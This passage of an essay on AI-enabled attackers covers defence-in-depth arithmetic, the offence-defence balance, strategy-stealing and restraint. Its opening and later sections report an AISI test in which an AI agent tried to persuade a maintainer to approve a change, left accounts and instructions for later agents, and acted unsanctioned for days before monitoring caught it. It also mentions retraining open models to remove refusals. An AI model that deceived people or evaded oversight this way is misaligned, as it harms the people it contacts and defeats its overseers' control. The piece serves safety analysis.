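The project had two kinds of shield, a requirement that the maintainer approve every change and the maintainer's own suspicion. The agent didn't get past the approval requirement by technical means, so it had to persuade the maintainer. The outcome then depended on suspicion, which can fail. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

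One case can show that something is possible, but not how often it succeeds. Even if the agent would have fooled half of all maintainers, a single attempt would still have ended in refusal half the time. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but those 10 runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic itself called the model's behavior severe.

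### What happens with five hundred attempts

An adversary with many copies can succeed by trying more often than a human could, even if it is no more persuasive. Suppose each target resists an attack 99 percent of the time, and the attacker reaches 500 targets. The chance that all of them resist is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so the attacker has about a 99.3 percent chance of at least one success.

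The harm depends on whether one success is enough for him. If the 500 are bank customers, he can expect to rob five of them, though each customer's risk is still only 1 percent. If they are bank employees, and any one of their passwords opens the bank's systems, he almost certainly gets in.

Independent layers of protection can make up for a large number of attempts. Let f be the chance that one layer fails, n the number of layers and N the number of attempts. The attacker gets through all n layers with probability fⁿ, so every attempt fails with probability (1 − fⁿ)ᴺ. *Defense in Depth* (2019) gives a formula for the number of layers that holds the chance of any success at a chosen level L. In these symbols,

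n = log(1 − (1 − L)^(1/N)) / log f.

If each layer fails 10 percent of the time, four layers keep the attacker's chance of success below 5 percent over 500 attempts. Only two more layers are needed to keep it below 5 percent over 50,000 attempts, a hundred times as many.

The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, but a persuasive adversary can make them fail together. Suppose one target in a hundred will switch off all her protections when a convincing caller asks her to. The failure rate then can't fall below 1 percent, however many layers the protector adds, and an attacker who reaches 500 targets again has a 99 percent chance of succeeding against at least one.

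The same calculation applies to restraint. If a protector has a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 500 would-be perpetrators, it has a 99.3 percent chance of missing at least one and misses five on average. Suppose each perpetrator would contact 500 people, no two would contact the same person, and every contact would succeed without protection. Shields that fail 1 percent of the time would leave 2,500 victims out of 250,000. Restraint that misses 1 percent of perpetrators would also leave 2,500, because the five who escape would reach 500 people each. Using both would leave 25. The real number would be higher, because the perpetrators who escape restraint are probably also the best at getting past shields.

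*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a race in which the attacker tries to get past each defence before the defender detects him, and finds that small changes in their relative speed can offset exponential changes in the number of attacks. In a simplified version, an attacker has to win ten such races in a row. If he and the defender are equally fast, he wins each race half the time and all ten once in 1,024 attempts. If detection is twice as fast, he wins each race a third of the time and all ten once in about 59,000 attempts, so he needs nearly 58 times as many attempts to succeed as often.

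Defenders can improve their odds by slowing the attacker down, even if they get no faster themselves. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* mentions human approval for risky actions, limits on transfer speed, and account lock-outs. A hold on large payments works the same way.

### When both sides spend more

If AI makes both attackers and defenders more capable, the result depends on which side gains more from the same improvement. Strategists call this the offence-defence balance, which compares how much each side must invest to win.

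Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied in 2019 how the balance changes as both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their finding for cybersecurity, which is that extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. Software with 100 hidden flaws shows how this can happen. Suppose that the attacker and the defender each find the same share of them, independently, and that the defender repairs every flaw she finds. The attacker can use only those that he finds and she misses:

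| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools at first give the attacker more to exploit. Once both sides find nearly everything, little remains for him.

This good outcome requires the defender to keep up. If the attacker finds 90 percent of the flaws and the defender still finds only 10 percent, the attacker can use 81 of them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* assumes continued investment only at leading technology companies. A large bank may well reach the bottom of the table, while a small charity with an old server stays exposed.

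The argument also works better for software than for people. A programmer who learns of a flaw can repair it in every copy of the program. Nobody can repair loneliness, fear or trust in a friendly voice this way, and the number of stories that exploit them may be unlimited. More investment on both sides may therefore make payment systems safe while the people who use them stay vulnerable.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker whose AI both strengthens his attacks and weakens the defender's AI. The more she invests in AI, the more he can undermine, so any initial advantage she has can shrink. She needn't stop investing, but this favours spending on defences that the attacker's AI can't erode, such as encryption and backups, before adding another filter to detect him.

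Criminals can also use defensive tools. Software that detects vulnerabilities, for example, helps them find flaws just as it helps programmers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some fields may favor attackers regardless of how much each side spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles likely to favor the attacker, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). According to the same paper, even a very capable AI for predicting protein structure probably could not easily find cures for poisons designed with a somewhat weaker one. If so, an AI could not use a cure to shield people from someone who threatened them with such a poison.

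The number of attacks can be a misleading measure of coercion. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that an aggressor could gain influence even while the risk of attack falls. If everybody gives in to a gang's threats, the gang never has to carry them out, and the number of attacks stays low. The paper questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favors overall, since the aim in either case is to move it toward defense.

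### Can people copy a hostile AI?

People who have capable AI of their own might keep up with a hostile system by imitating it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) examines the assumption that whatever strategy an AI with conflicting goals uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could gain about as much with an analogous one. If the hostile AI makes money by trading, people's own AI can make the same trades and keep the profit for them. If people start with 99 percent of the world's resources, copying should let them keep about 99 percent.

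Christiano lists ways the assumption could fail, several of which concern threats and deception. People need air, food and protection from disease. An AI that cares about none of these can threaten people with a plague without facing the same threat in return.

An adversary can also exploit the fact that people can be persuaded. If an AI faithfully does what the woman wants, the adversary can get around it by persuading her to want something else, just as the fake bank employee doesn't have to break into an account if he can talk its owner into emptying it for him. An AI with fixed goals doesn't have this weakness, because its goals don't depend on the wishes of someone who could be persuaded.

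Isolation protects against both dangers. People could live behind barriers that keep out disease, and could speak only to those their AI had checked. But they would lose a great deal, especially if they could no longer talk freely to one another. Their lives would resemble that of a target who avoids blackmail by staying at home.

The majority also can't copy every threat. Suppose a hostile group holds 1 percent of all resources and threatens to destroy them all unless it gets 10 percent. Carrying out the threat would lose the group its 1 percent and everyone else their 99 percent. If the majority made the same threat in return, it would be less believable, because the majority would lose 99 percent to take 1 percent from the group.

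Christiano concludes that a majority doesn't have to respond to such threats with threats of its own. Where imitation fails, it can restrain the minority instead, using its advantage in money, computers and people to keep the group from getting the means of destruction. This requires the majority to notice the danger in time and act together, and Yudkowsky's argument about a single aggressor is most worrying if it can't. An adversary that moves first may already have the weapon, and trying to stop it could then cause the harm that everybody wanted to prevent.

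#### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who also questioned Davidson's proposal, doubts that people could copy a hostile AI's strategies. In comments on Christiano's post, he argues that hostile systems can exploit people's mistakes, and that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect many of that user's mistakes. Some strategies may be too subtle for people to understand, let alone copy.

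Christiano replies that the user can leave the strategy to her AI. She can tell the AI to gather influence that she can later use however she likes, and to make sure that she stays in control of it. Dai objects that this instruction is much broader than the narrow, easily checked requests that make such an AI seem safe. Christiano answers that he means what the user would want after reflection, which the AI has to estimate.

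Their dispute matters more when the adversary is persuasive. If the AI follows the wishes she expresses, a liar can influence what it does by deceiving her. If it follows its own estimate of what she would want on reflection, it can refuse to send her savings to the liar, but it can also refuse other things she has good reason to want. Christiano himself worries that people might hand their resources to a hostile AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

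Dai also thinks that if copying were too hard, people might do better to seek an advantage big enough to prevent hostile AI systems from arising, or to get the world's governments to prevent them together. Both are restraint on a very large scale, and the first would create the kind of master that Sparrow fears.

### Restraint needs the upper hand

Encryption lets a weak party resist a strong one, but restraint seldom does, because the protector has to overpower the adversary or control something the adversary needs. The protector usually also has to obey the law, while the adversary may rent computers with stolen money.

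AISI had an advantage in its own test because the agents ran on its machines, and its staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned behavior had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI wasn't monitoring the test itself as it ran. Being able to switch off an adversary helps little until someone notices what it is doing. If a criminal had run the agent on his own computers, AISI could not have switched it off.

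Limits that a developer builds into a model have the same weakness. A company can train its model to refuse to write extortion letters, and monitor customers' accounts for attempts to get around the refusal. But some developers publish open models, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and retrain until the models stop refusing. The developer can't see what these users ask for or take the copies back.

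A developer's limits restrain criminals only until an open model can do the same job. Suppose open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If the leading closed model becomes good enough to run a convincing bank scam in January, criminals can have an equally good one without limits in May. The limits are still useful because they give banks four months to repair their own systems using the leading models. If the repairs take six months, criminals have two months to exploit the flaws.

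A lead of this kind helps less in some fields than in others. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that the leader keeps little advantage when performance approaches a ceiling. Persuasion may have such a ceiling, since there is presumably a limit to how much words can change someone's mind in fifteen minutes. Once open models get close to that limit, a better closed model won't help the defenders much, and the outcome will depend on whether persuading people is easier than protecting them.

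Restraint can still work against a cleverer adversary if it targets a resource that cleverness doesn't replace. The scammer behind the fake bank call needs an account that can receive the money, however persuasive his software is. A bank can delay the first withdrawals from every new account without knowing what he said on the phone. He can look for another way to get paid, but each one he loses makes the next call less profitable, even if he tells a better story.
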